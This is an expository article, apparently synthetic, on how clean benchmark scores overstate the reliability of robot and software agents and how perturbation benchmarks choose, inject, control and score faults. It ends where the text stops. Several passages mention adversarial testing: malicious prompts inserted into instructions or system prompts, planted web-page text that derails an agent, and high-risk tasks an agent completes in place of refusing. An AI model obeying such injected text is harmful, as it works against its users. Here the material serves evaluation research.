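# Testing AI agents under realistic perturbations: how far clean benchmark scores overstate reliability

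## What a clean test score measures and when it overstates reliability

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, acting on its surroundings and reacting to what happens. Some agents steer robots through buildings or control robot arms. Others click through web pages or call software services such as a flight-booking system. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reached the goal.

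Most benchmarks test agents in clean conditions, with sharp camera images, well-formed instructions and tools that return correct results. A growing number repeat the same tasks with perturbations, which are controlled changes to the agent's inputs, actions or surroundings that leave the goal unchanged. Comparing the two success rates shows how much a perturbation lowers the agent's performance. How far the clean score overstates reliability in use also depends on how often that kind of change occurs where the agent works.

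### One episode, with and without a smudge

Every agent runs a loop of observation, decision and action. When a home robot fetches a red mug from the kitchen, the observation is a camera frame, perhaps with a depth map that gives the distance to each surface. A model turns the frame and the instruction into a decision, such as turning left. The motors carry out the turn, and the camera captures a new frame from the new position. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion, and an episode as one complete attempt, from a defined starting state to success, failure or a time-out. It also distinguishes the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the loop, executes the actions and handles retries. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a benchmark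 score measures the model and harness together.

Now suppose there is a greasy mark in the middle of the robot's camera lens. The mug hasn't moved and the task is the same, but the mark blocks part of every frame, and the robot may drive past the kitchen door. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate indoors, imitates this fault by placing a black disc over the centre of the camera image. Clean episodes have no disc, and they usually lack the other defects of real hardware too. For instance, the simulator NavTrust uses renders idealised depth, whereas real depth cameras produce noise, lose readings on glass and pick up false echoes near corners.

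The same smudge would matter less to an image classifier, a program that labels one picture at a time, because a mistake on one picture does not affect the next. When the robot takes a wrong turn, it changes what its camera sees next, so the robot makes its next decision from a place it should not have reached.

### How large the overstatement is

Let S_0 be the agent's success rate in clean conditions and S_c its success rate under some other condition c, such as a smudged lens. Let w_c be the share of episodes in real use that take place under condition c. The shares, including the share w_0 of clean episodes, add up to 1. The agent's success rate in use is then the weighted average

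S_use = Σ w_c S_c

and the clean score overstates it by

S_0 − S_use = Σ w_c (S_0 − S_c).

Each fault thus contributes its frequency times its damage. The clean condition contributes nothing, since there S_c equals S_0.

These invented numbers for the mug-fetching robot illustrate the point. The robot and its success rates are the same in both columns of shares, and only the surroundings differ.

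| Condition | Success rate | Share of episodes in a tidy flat | Share of episodes in a dusty workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 85% | 40% |
| Dim light | 0.70 | 8% | 20% |
| Smudged lens | 0.50 | 5% | 30% |
| Garbled instruction | 0.40 | 2% | 10% |
| **Success rate in use** | | **0.77** | **0.65** |
| **Overstatement by the clean score** | | **3 points** | **15 points** |

A buyer who relied on the clean score would hardly notice the error in the flat. In the workshop, the buyer would expect four successes in five and get fewer than two in three, even though the robot is the same.

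The formula limits the overstatement in two ways. A harmless fault, for which S_c equals S_0, adds nothing to it, however common the fault is. Rare faults can add only a little, even when they are severe. If every faulty episode in the flat failed, the overstatement still could not exceed 15% of 0.80, or 12 points. So a benchmark can correctly report a sharp drop in success under some fault while the clean score remains a decent forecast for most users.

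A common summary of a perturbation test, the unweighted mean over all the faults, can understate reliability when the faults are severe, because it assumes that one of them is always present. For this robot the mean is 0.53, which is 24 points below its true success rate in the flat and about 12 points below it in the workshop. In the flat, the mean's error is more than seven times as large as the clean score's.

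The formula's conditions must not overlap, so a smudged lens at dusk needs its own row, and two faults together may lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A light smudge and a heavy one are also different conditions. The formula also assumes a fixed mix of tasks. If people mostly ask the robot for things that the benchmark never included, S_0 is the wrong starting point even without any faults.

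Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, give a more general version that also covers this last problem. They treat performance in use as an expectation over all the situations an agent meets in deployment, and benchmarks as samples from a different, narrower distribution. They also allow extra weight on rare situations with grave consequences. This makes sense when possible failures include a robot falling down the stairs, but the result is then an assessment of risk rather than an estimate of average success.

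The share w_c is hard to specify. Classical reliability engineering calls the full set of these shares the operational profile, and defines reliability as the probability of working without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents built on language models. Such an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, and the software around it keeps changing, so there is no fixed distribution of demands to average over. This seems right for general-purpose assistants, but the problem is smaller for a robot that works in one warehouse, where an operator could count how often the lens is dirty.

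### Small errors over many steps

A fault that has little effect on each step can still greatly lower S_c. Suppose that an episode fails if any step fails, and that each step succeeds independently with probability p. An episode of N steps then succeeds with probability p^N. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.97 reduces an agent's success rate on a 20-step task from 82% to 54%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 0.99 per step | Success at 0.97 per step | Difference |
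|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2 points |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 27 points |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 39 points |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 13 points |

The one-step row matches the classifier's situation, with two extra errors per hundred inputs. For the agent, two extra errors per hundred steps lower its score by 27 points on 20-step tasks. The loss does not keep growing with task length, because at 200 steps the agent mostly fails even in clean conditions. The length of a benchmark's tasks therefore partly determines how fragile an agent looks, and a fault will seem mild on tasks that are either very short or nearly hopeless.

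How much a clean score overstates reliability also depends on how often the perturbation occurs. If a smudged lens causes this drop from 0.99 to 0.97, and the lens is smudged in 5% of episodes, the overstatement is about 1.4 points instead of 27.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to show that, if each step succeeds independently with the same probability, small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. In the numbers above, raising step accuracy from 0.97 to 0.99 increases the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from about 23 steps to about 69.

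There is some evidence that real agents behave roughly like this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed results from a suite of research-engineering tasks and found that they fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then falls exponentially with task length, so every agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of the one-hour tasks and a quarter of the two-hour tasks. Ord takes the good fit as a hint that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the task, but the results come from only one suite of tasks.

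Both assumptions behind p^N are doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself reports that language models do not keep a constant step accuracy and may correct their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are on long tasks. The true success rate is lower than p^N if accuracy drops as a run gets longer, and higher if errors cluster in a few bad episodes. In an extreme case where 3% of episodes go wrong at every step and the rest go wrong at none, the average step accuracy and the success rate over 20 steps are both 0.97.

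Recovery matters most. If the robot makes an error at 5% of its steps, but notices and repairs 80% of those errors before they do harm, the remaining errors affect 1% of steps. It then succeeds on 82% of 20-step tasks, the same rate as a robot with a step accuracy of 0.99 and no recovery. Suppose a smudge on the lens causes no additional errors but makes it harder for the robot to see that it has gone off course, so that it repairs only 40% of its errors. The remaining errors now affect 3% of steps, and success drops to 54%. This drop can't be predicted from the clean score, because a robot that makes many errors and repairs most of them can get the same score as one that makes few errors and repairs none. A good exponential fit doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

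How well current agents recover seems to depend on whether the error is explicit. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to survive in a persistent simulated world, reports that most configurations eventually recover from explicit errors. Every configuration that ran out of food later foraged and ate, and every builder whose chosen site was rejected later started a project at a valid one, though recovery often took a lot of trial and error. The agents did much worse with omissions that triggered no error message, such as leaving out a preparation step they had read about early on. A smudged lens is more like these omissions than like a tool that returns an error code.

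*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together, and traced each failure back to the step where it began. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, a problem was flagged but no response removed the error. These figures don't measure how often agents recover in general, because the sample included only runs that failed. The annotations also came from a language model, which read each run only once.

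Design choices also shift the balance. *LEAD* (2026) describes a no-recovery bottleneck in systems that split a long problem into steps and run each step in isolation. Local errors become irreversible because no later step has the context to notice them, so the assumption that one failed step ruins the episode is close to true for these systems. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) still breaks its task into the smallest possible pieces, because an agent that focuses on one tiny step at a time makes fewer errors per step. The two positions are compatible, but without recovery, success depends entirely on p. An even chance of finishing a million steps requires an error rate of no more than about 0.7 per million, which leaves very little room for a fault that lowers p even slightly.

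### Robustness, consistency and trustworthiness

Robustness is how little an agent's performance changes under perturbation. Consistency is how similar its results are when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. The two are easy to confuse because a user sees an unexpected failure when either is low.

Suppose two agents both score 60% in clean conditions. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task on every run. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task repeatedly, computing its success rate p̂ and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent gets 1, the maximum, and the second gets 0.04. A developer can find out which tasks the first agent fails and avoid giving it those, but the second agent has no fixed set of tasks to avoid. The second agent would still count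 as perfectly robust if it also scored 60% under perturbed conditions.

Robustness is a poor measure of competence. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time in every condition keeps all of its clean performance when faults are introduced. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for low-scoring agents and report absolute success rates alongside the share of clean performance that each agent keeps.

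Inconsistency also makes robustness harder to measure. If an agent's results vary between identical runs, comparing one clean run with one perturbed run is not enough to separate the effect of the fault from chance.

Trustworthiness is the broadest and least settled of the three terms. Qi and colleagues object that authors use it variously to mean safety, helpfulness or whatever an evaluation does not otherwise cover. They define it as reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical alignment, and operational integrity, which includes staying within budget and leaving an auditable record. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, defines trustworthiness as sustained safe success and applies the term to the whole deployed system, including its brakes and the people with authority to stop it. The survey also criticizes plain completion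 rates because they count safe and unsafe successes alike. The formula above, for example, counts a robot as successful if it delivers the mug after knocking over a lamp.

Despite its name, NavTrust mainly measures robustness, the share of clean performance that an agent retains when images, depth readings or instructions degrade. A high score would not establish most of what Qi and colleagues or the embodied survey require for trustworthiness. Rabanser and colleagues avoid the term "trustworthiness" because in the AI literature it also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. They prefer "reliability", which they divide into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual chance of success) and safety (in the narrow sense of bounded harm when something goes wrong). In one of their examples, two file-management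 agents both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A success rate, whether clean or perturbed, does not measure how harmful the failures are.

Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as part of reliability, while Qi and colleagues treat it as a separate property. Understanding a claim that an agent is "reliable" or "trustworthy" therefore requires checking what its authors measured.

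### From image classifiers to agents

Testing under controlled faults is older than AI agents. Speech researchers had standard collections of noisy test audio by 2000, because every recogniser had to deal with street noise and background chatter. Agent benchmarks inherited their version of the method from computer vision. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. Each type came in five severities, for a total of 75 versions of the test. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked researchers not to train their networks on the same corruptions.

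At the time, most work on robustness in vision tested the worst case through adversarial attacks, which are changes an opponent computes to fool a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test the average case, using the kind of image damage that occurs without an opponent.

Their main result is an early example of accuracy on clean images improving without a matching gain in robustness. Between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the later ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Errors on corrupted images also fell, but only because the newer network made fewer errors on all images. The extra errors caused by corruption did not fall. If AlexNet's increase counts as 100, ResNet-50's was 105. Some other designs did reduce the increase, to about 89 for a network called ResNeXt-50, so the pattern was not universal.

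Hendrycks and Dietterich gave an earlier form of the formula for success in use. They define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions, weighted by approximately how often each occurs in the real world. Their benchmark score leaves out these frequencies. It adds up a classifier's errors over five severities, divides by AlexNet's errors to adjust for difficulty, and averages the 15 corruption types equally. This is a reasonable shortcut for comparing classifiers but not for forecasting accuracy in use, particularly since the severities range from "negligible to pulverizing".

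Two years later, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to navigation agents in *RobustNav*. They corrupted the camera image and also changed the outcomes of the agent's movements, which has no counterpart in image classification. Some standard navigation agents did much worse under these corruptions or failed outright. NavTrust adapts some of its image faults from ImageNet-C and adds faulty depth readings and altered instructions.

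For software agents, which have no camera lens, Rabanser and colleagues make tools time out or return errors, rename and reorder fields in the data the agent receives, and reword the user's request. They inject the tool faults with a fixed probability of 20%. They chose that rate rather than measuring how often such faults occur, so it is not an estimate of w_c. NavTrust also sets its weights by choice, giving every fault in a group the same weight, and picks severities meant to cause "significant but realistic degradation".

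## Choosing the perturbations, their severity and the controls

Builders of perturbation benchmarks usually take an existing clean benchmark, keep its tasks and success checks, and add code that interferes with the agent's loop of observation, decision and action. Much of the recent work on robot arms uses four suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. The measured drop in an agent's success depends on where the code interferes, how strongly it does so, and which run the builder uses for comparison.

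### Where the fault enters

A perturbation's injection point is the place where it enters the loop. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It sorts 22 perturbations by injection point: ten alter the camera images, four the instruction, three the arm's reported state, three the commands on their way to the motors, and two the scene. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the robot's hardware and setup, in 11 ways, including a twisted camera mount and worn gripper pads. Software agents have another injection point, the results their tools return. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrupts both these results and the user's messages.

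| Injection point | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Jiang and colleagues delete depth readings, as a glass door would | The colour image, the instruction and the building |
| Instruction | Chen and colleagues add typing and speech-recognition errors | The scene, the goal and the success check |
| Reported body state | Cui and colleagues add random error to the hand position that the model receives | The camera images, and the true position that the arm's controller reads |
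| Action | Cui and colleagues rotate every commanded movement by a few degrees | The first camera image and the reported state |
| Tools | Wang and colleagues cut off part of the data that a tool returns | The user's request and the goal |
| Surroundings | Cui and colleagues raise or lower the table, with the objects on it | The robot's mount on the floor, and the instruction |

The label depends on where the perturbation enters, even when its effects spread. For example, Chen and colleagues count a change in how an object slides as a change to the surroundings, although it also changes the later camera images.

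The same error can have very different effects depending on where it is injected. Cui and colleagues added random errors of 2 cm to the hand position reported to OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA model, and it still completed 96% of its tasks on one LIBERO suite. When they fed the same errors to the controller that moves the arm, success fell to 47%. A benchmark that included only the first test and labeled it "position noise" would overstate how well the robot copes with a faulty joint sensor, because such a fault usually affects both the model's input and the controller.

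Benchmark builders disagree about which faults belong in the test. In a pilot for LIBERO-RIG, delaying every command by 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues still left delay out of the score, because an engineer can fix the problem without changing the model, by having the surrounding software (the harness) wait for the arm to settle before asking the model for a new plan. Chen and colleagues include delay in LIBERO-MOR. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing models, but a buyer gets the model and its harness together and will have the delay problem until somebody fixes the harness.

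### What makes a perturbation realistic

NavTrust models its depth errors on published studies that measured real depth cameras, including time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance by timing reflected light. Light that bounces off a corner or a glossy surface arrives late, so the camera reports too great a distance. NavTrust's model of a dim image has separate terms for the random arrival of photons and for several kinds of noise in the camera's electronics. These measurements support the form of each fault but don't establish how strong it should be or how often a robot will meet it.

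Logs of real use give better evidence of how often perturbations occur. Wang and colleagues combined manual annotation with frequency counts in large logs of user-agent interactions. They found that users made ambiguous requests, contradicted themselves, included irrelevant detail, drifted between topics and tested the agent's limits. Tool calls failed or returned incomplete data, wrong facts, misleading content or large amounts of useless text. They kept the types of noise that were both common and harmful to the interaction. This is a sensible way to find problems worth fixing, but it excludes noise that is common and harmless, so an average over the remaining types will show a larger loss than an average over everything in the logs.

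Without measurements or logs, builders choose perturbations by their own judgement. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-use agents, which operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. It applies nine corruptions to the 369 desktop tasks of the OSWorld benchmark, including pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, overlapping windows, stray clicks, a lost network connection and a demand to log in. The paper describes all nine as frequent in daily computer use. Most office workers would recognise them, but that is weak evidence of how often each one happens. A pop-up may appear every hour and a change of resolution once a year, but an unweighted average counts them equally.

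AgentHijack partly makes up for this by letting researchers configure each corruption, for instance the text of a pop-up or the step at which a stray click lands. A company could set these to match its own machines. Cui and colleagues' work has the same gap, and they do not claim that even their mildest settings represent measured drift in real robots.

### Faults and attacks

An opponent who wants the agent to fail will not pick faults at their natural frequency. Benchmark builders therefore try to keep adversarial attacks apart from ordinary faults, and Sun and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. They describe a computer by its possible states S, the observations O that the agent receives, the actions A it can take and the rule T for what each action does. (S here means states, where the earlier formulas used it for success rates.) R is a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the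 final state meets the task's goal. In slightly simplified notation:

Corruption robustness = average of R(x | c(S), c(O), A, c(T)) over tasks x in D and corruptions c in C

Adversarial robustness = average of R(x′ | S, O, A, T) over tasks x′ in D′

In the corruption formula, D contains ordinary tasks, and the corruption c damages the computer or the agent's view of it. In the adversarial formula, the computer works normally, but D′ contains high-risk tasks such as illegal acts or leaking private data. A high R is then undesirable because it means the agent is completing tasks that it should refuse.

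Adversarial attacks in computer vision, by contrast, make a classifier fail at its ordinary task. If someone plants a sentence in a web page to derail an agent that is booking a flight, the definition would also class that sentence as a corruption, because the user's task has not changed, even though an opponent wrote it. A more useful test, which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to images, is whether a perturbation represents the average case or the worst case that an opponent could choose.

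By that test, NavTrust mixes natural perturbations with attacks. Jiang and colleagues group five kinds of change as instruction corruptions. Three are natural or at least harmless in intent: rewriting the instruction in another style, capitalising key words, and masking some of the words. The other two are malicious prompts, added either before the instruction or in the hidden system prompt that sets up the model. NavTrust's summary score averages over the whole group, including the attacks.

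Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its clean success under each of the three natural changes and 30% under each of the two attacks. Its average across all five is 66%, which is too low for a warehouse where only trained staff give instructions and too high for a robot in a public lobby that somebody is trying to sabotage. Attacks through the system prompt also apply to only two of the three instruction-following agents in NavTrust, so the third agent's average cannot cover the same set. Reporting natural changes and attacks separately would solve both problems without extra testing.

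AgentNoiseBench mixes faults and attacks in a different way. Its types of noise come from logs, but a language model writes the actual noise, and Wang and colleagues tune that model's prompt θ to do as much damage as possible:

θ* = the θ that maximises L(A_ref, G(x; θ)), provided that G(x; θ) remains solvable

Here x is a user message or a tool result, G(x; θ) is the noisy version that the generator writes, and L is the loss of performance of a reference agent A_ref. After tuning, the prompt is frozen and used for every agent. The tuned prompt produces harsher noise than is typical in the logs. This noise is useful for finding weaknesses, but success rates measured under it are probably too pessimistic as estimates of success under ordinary noise.

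The choice of reference agent could also bias the comparison, because noise tuned against one model might hurt that model most. Wang and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 as their example of a reference agent and also test it. Their results show no sign of this bias, since o3 kept more of its clean success under tool noise than any other model on one of the two main benchmarks.

### Whether the perturbed task is still fair

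A failure counts against an agent only if success was possible. If a robot's camera lens is completely black, its failure to fetch a mug is no evidence about its software.

Cui and colleagues check this in several ways. For faults in the commands, they replay a human demonstration through a controller that corrects for the fault. For example, if the fault rotates every movement by 10 degrees, the controller first rotates the demonstrated movement by 10 degrees the other way. These replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of the rate of ordinary replays, so the faulty arm can still do the job. The excess over 100% is due to chance.

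Replaying a demonstration does not work when the robot's base has moved, so for such faults they wrote a controller that follows the demonstrated path while continually checking the arm's true position. It failed to certify 30 of the conditions or directions they tried. But on 29 of these, at least one model reached 30% or more of its clean success rate, and on the other, four models succeeded 20 times in total. The controller was worse than the models. On one suite, it succeeded in only about 60% to 70% of attempts even under the mildest faults, where every model scored above 90%.

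Cui and colleagues first used the controller as a filter and scored only the conditions it certified. This removed conditions that were hard but possible. It raised the average scores of four models by 0.7 to 1.6 points, with larger gains for the fragile ones, and reversed the order of two models under changes of table height. They now score all 210 conditions and publish the results of the checks separately. They guarantee only that either a controller that knows the fault or a tested model has solved each condition. This guarantee is fairly weak, since each condition covers ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, and one success among 500 episodes does not show that the other 499 are possible.

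Camera faults leave the arm working normally, but the camera may no longer show what the robot needs to see. To check for this, LIBERO-RIG's visibility audit plays a demonstration back under every altered camera and flags an episode as blind if any object that matters to the goal appears in fewer than 5% of the sampled frames. It flagged 2,017 of 40,000 episodes, or 5%, so blind episodes can explain at most 5 points of lost success averaged over all the camera faults. However, they cluster in four of the harsher settings, where they could make up as much as a quarter of the episodes. LIBERO-RIG publishes a list of the blind episodes but keeps them in the score, as it does with everything else its checks flag. In one setting with no blind episodes, OpenVLA-OFT's success still fell to 23%, so the model failed there with the goal in view.

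Software faults raise the same problem. One of AgentHijack's corruptions requires a password that the agent does not know. The best response may be to stop and tell the user. If the success check covers only the computer's final state, an agent that does this gets the same zero as one that types random passwords until it runs out of steps. Wang and colleagues include solvability as a condition in their formula, but someone or something still has to judge whether each piece of noise leaves the task solvable. For example, when a tool returns a wrong flight time, the task remains solvable only if the agent can find the right one another way.

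Instructions are the hardest case because they define what counts as success, and a perturbation can damage that definition. NavTrust masks words that seem unimportant, such as "the" and adjectives with little spatial meaning. But in "walk past the small table and stop at the door", the agent needs the word "small" if the room has two tables. As more words are masked, more routes fit the remaining instruction, but the success check still accepts only the original destination, so an agent left with no words can reach it only by luck.

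Chen and colleagues openly accept this for LIBERO-MOR. Their ambiguous instructions give the model less information, but the original goal and success check stay the same. If the scene has two black bowls and the instruction no longer says which one to lift, a robot that picks one at random follows the instruction but fails the check half the time.

Success under a vague instruction is hard to interpret too. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction entirely in *LIBERO-Plus*, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one LIBERO suite hardly changed. The model had apparently learned which action goes with which scene and did not need the instruction, so it would have appeared robust in a test with ambiguous wording. Running the benchmark once with blank instructions is an easy way to check whether success depends on them. A builder can also accept every outcome that fits the vague instruction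 or, in a conversational benchmark, let the agent question a simulated user. A VLA model that outputs only movements cannot ask questions.

### Setting the severity

LIBERO-RIG expresses severity in physical units. The camera mount twists by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 25 degrees, and the robot's base shifts by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 cm. An operator can measure the twist of a real camera and look up what to expect. However, severity in these units can't be compared across faults. A camera twist of 10 degrees and a base shift of 5 cm are both level 3, but there is no way to tell whether they are equally severe. Cui and colleagues report that camera position is the most damaging fault at that level, but the ranking depends partly on their choice of a 20-degree arc for the camera's movement. They treat the levels as an order and not as a common scale. Even the order breaks down for the controller's command rate,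 where the five levels are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 commands per second against a normal rate of 20.

NavTrust generally uses one fixed intensity for its image and depth faults, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.5 for two of their datasets and 0.6 for the third. This keeps the number of runs manageable, but the scale has no physical meaning that an operator could check, and a single setting doesn't show how performance changes with severity, which can differ greatly between models. In LIBERO-MOR, which uses three levels, OpenVLA-OFT keeps 61% of its clean success under mild motion blur, 29% under medium blur and 2% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA stays near 68% throughout. The two models would look similar if they were tested only under mild blur, and testing only under strong blur would suggest that OpenVLA-OFT hardly works.

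A third approach is to run several reference models on every perturbed task and rate a task harder the fewer of them succeed. This puts all kinds of fault on one scale and guarantees that the levels differ in difficulty for at least some models, but the scale then depends on the models it is supposed to measure.

Suppose five models are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any perturbed task. The builder runs four of them once and puts the tasks that all four failed, about one in sixteen, into the hardest level. On those runs, the four reference models score 0% at that level by construction, while the fifth scores about 50% and looks far more robust, although it is no better. Running the reference models again would remove this effect of luck, but not the effect of a weakness they share. If none of the four has a wrist camera, for example, the hardest level will mostly contain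 tasks that are hard without one, and a new model that has one will do well for that reason alone. The fall in the reference models' success from one level to the next is also not a finding, because the builder sorted the tasks that way.

### Matched runs and runs at zero strength

The basic control is a matched clean run, an unperturbed attempt at the same task from the same starting state. LIBERO-MOR pairs every perturbed episode with a clean one. It runs each model on 40 tasks with five random seeds, which gives 200 clean episodes, and repeats those 200 under each of the 66 combinations of fault and severity. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so reusing it reproduces the starting positions.

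Matching clean and perturbed episodes gives a more precise estimate of the loss from the same number of episodes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 190 of 200 clean episodes and 180 of 200 perturbed ones, a loss of 5 points. If the two sets were unrelated, the 95% margin of error on that loss would be about 5.1 points, so the loss could be chance. With matched episodes, the builder can count how many outcomes changed. If 12 went from success to failure and 2 from failure to success, the margin shrinks to about 3.6 points, well below the loss. However, reusing one clean set for every fault puts the same error into every comparison. If the clean success rate is 3 points too high by chance, all 66 losses will be 3 points too large.

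Cui and colleagues also fixed the perturbations before the runs by writing every value into files, including whether the camera twists left or right in a given episode, so every model faces the same faults. This is harder when a language model writes the noise. AgentNoiseBench gives all agents the same generator with the same prompt, but the generator rewrites whatever the agent has just received, so two agents that call different tools will receive different noise.

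A clean run can also expose errors in the test software whose effects might otherwise be blamed on the perturbations. In an early LIBERO-RIG trial, a model called X-VLA had clean success rates between 1% and 57%, depending on the suite, because the model's movement commands were being converted incorrectly. After Cui and colleagues removed the faulty conversion, clean success was 97.6%.

An ordinary clean run does not test the perturbation code, which may compress an image twice or slow down the agent's loop. The agent would then fail more often for reasons unrelated to the intended perturbation. To check for this, evaluators can run the same code at zero strength, with a camera rotation of 0 degrees or 0% of the words masked, and confirm that the results match the clean run.

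LIBERO-RIG contains something close to this. One of its models, NORA, does not use the wrist camera, so twisting that camera should change nothing, but 30 of 2,000 episodes ended differently from the clean run, with a net gain of four successes. A second model, LingBot-VA, does not read the arm's reported position, yet when that position was badly wrong, it scored 2.2 points higher than in its clean run. Cui and colleagues have not established whether the perturbation code or tiny numerical differences caused this, and they decline to interpret any difference of that size. These results give a rough idea of how small an effect the benchmark can detect.

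A builder should check that a fault reaches the model, because one that doesn't can look like perfect robustness in a table of scores. NORA's results under errors in the reported position matched its clean results episode for episode, since the model never receives the position.

### How many episodes are enough

If an agent succeeds in 95% of n independent episodes, the standard error of that rate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n). For 200 episodes this is about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±3 points. The margin is widest at a success rate of 50%, where it is about ±7 points. So 200 episodes are enough to show that a fault halves an agent's success rate, but not to distinguish a harmless fault from one that lowers the rate by 2 points.

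But episodes of the same task are not independent. An agent that cannot open the microwave will fail from nearly every starting position, so running that task 50 times adds little information about other tasks. The margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of episodes per task and ρ is the correlation between episodes of the same task. The 0.3 used for ρ below is an assumption.

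| How the 200 episodes are spread | Margin at 95% success, with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 episode each | ±3.0 points |
| 40 tasks, 5 episodes each | ±4.5 points |
| 10 tasks, 20 episodes each | ±7.8 points |

The effect is just as large in real data. Cui and colleagues pooled 168,000 episodes at their middle severity. Treating the episodes as independent gave a range of 76.5% to 76.9% for the success rate. They then repeatedly redrew each suite's ten tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and the recomputed rates ranged from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide. A builder with a fixed budget should therefore add tasks before repetitions.

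The wider margin is the right one for predicting success on other, similar tasks. Someone who cares only about the benchmark's tasks, such as a factory manager whose robot will do exactly those ten jobs, can use the narrower one.

A fault with no statistically clear effect may still be harmful, because the test may have been too small to detect the harm. Cui and colleagues call a severity level harmless only if the whole 95% interval for the retained share of clean success lies above 95%. Their mildest level meets this standard, with an interval of 97.8% to 98.4%, but the next level does not, at 89.6% to 91.6%. The opposite mistake, treating a harmless fault as harmful, becomes likely when a benchmark has many settings. Among 66 harmless settings, about three would show a "significant" effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

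### One fault at a time or several together

LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR both apply one fault per episode, so if success falls, the builder knows which fault caused it. This also keeps the number of episodes down. The 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR form 231 pairs, and testing every pair at all nine combinations of severity would take about 416,000 episodes per model instead of 13,200.

Single faults are enough to predict the effect of a pair only if the faults don't interact, and Fei and colleagues propose a measure of this. They take the four success rates with neither fault, with each fault alone and with both, and divide each by the sum of the four, so that they add up to 1. Call the results p_00, p_10, p_01 and p_11. The gap is

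Δ = p_11 − (p_10 + p_11)(p_01 + p_11)

which is the covariance of the two faults among successful episodes when all four conditions are equally common. A negative Δ means that the pair does more harm than the two faults would if they acted independently. A little algebra turns this into a simpler rule: Δ is zero exactly when the share of success retained under both faults equals the product of the shares retained under each.

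If the mug-fetching robot succeeds in 80% of clean episodes, 60% in dim light and 40% with a blurred lens, it retains 75% of its clean success under the first fault and 50% under the second. If the faults don't interact, it should retain 37.5% under both, a success rate of 30%. If it manages only 10%, Δ is about −0.04. Multiplying the retained fractions is only one possible rule. Another is to subtract the two losses, 20 and 40 points, from 80%, which predicts 20%. A robot that manages 25% does worse than the first rule predicts and better than the second predicts. Because the choice of rule can decide whether the faults appear to make each other worse, a builder has to choose one before looking at the results.

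Testing every pair is rarely necessary, because some faults share a cause and so occur together. Dim light makes a camera image both darker and noisier, and NavTrust combines the two in a single corruption. A faulty position sensor in a robot arm gives wrong readings to both the model and the controller. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their standard test understates this fault by design, because it corrupts only the readings sent to the model.

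## How robustness is scored

A perturbation test measures an agent's clean success rate S_0 and its success rate S_c under each fault c. Benchmarks combine these numbers in different ways, and which of two agents looks more robust can depend on the method used.

### Success, drop and retention

The simplest score is S_c itself. Someone who knows that a robot will always work in dim light needs only this number.

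The drop, S_0 − S_c, is how many fewer attempts per hundred succeed when the fault is present. The clean score overstates reliability by the sum of these drops, each multiplied by how often its fault occurs.

Retention is S_c / S_0, the share of clean success that survives the fault. Jiang and colleagues average it over the K faults in a group and call the result the Performance Retention Score:

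PRS = (1/K) Σ m_k / m_0

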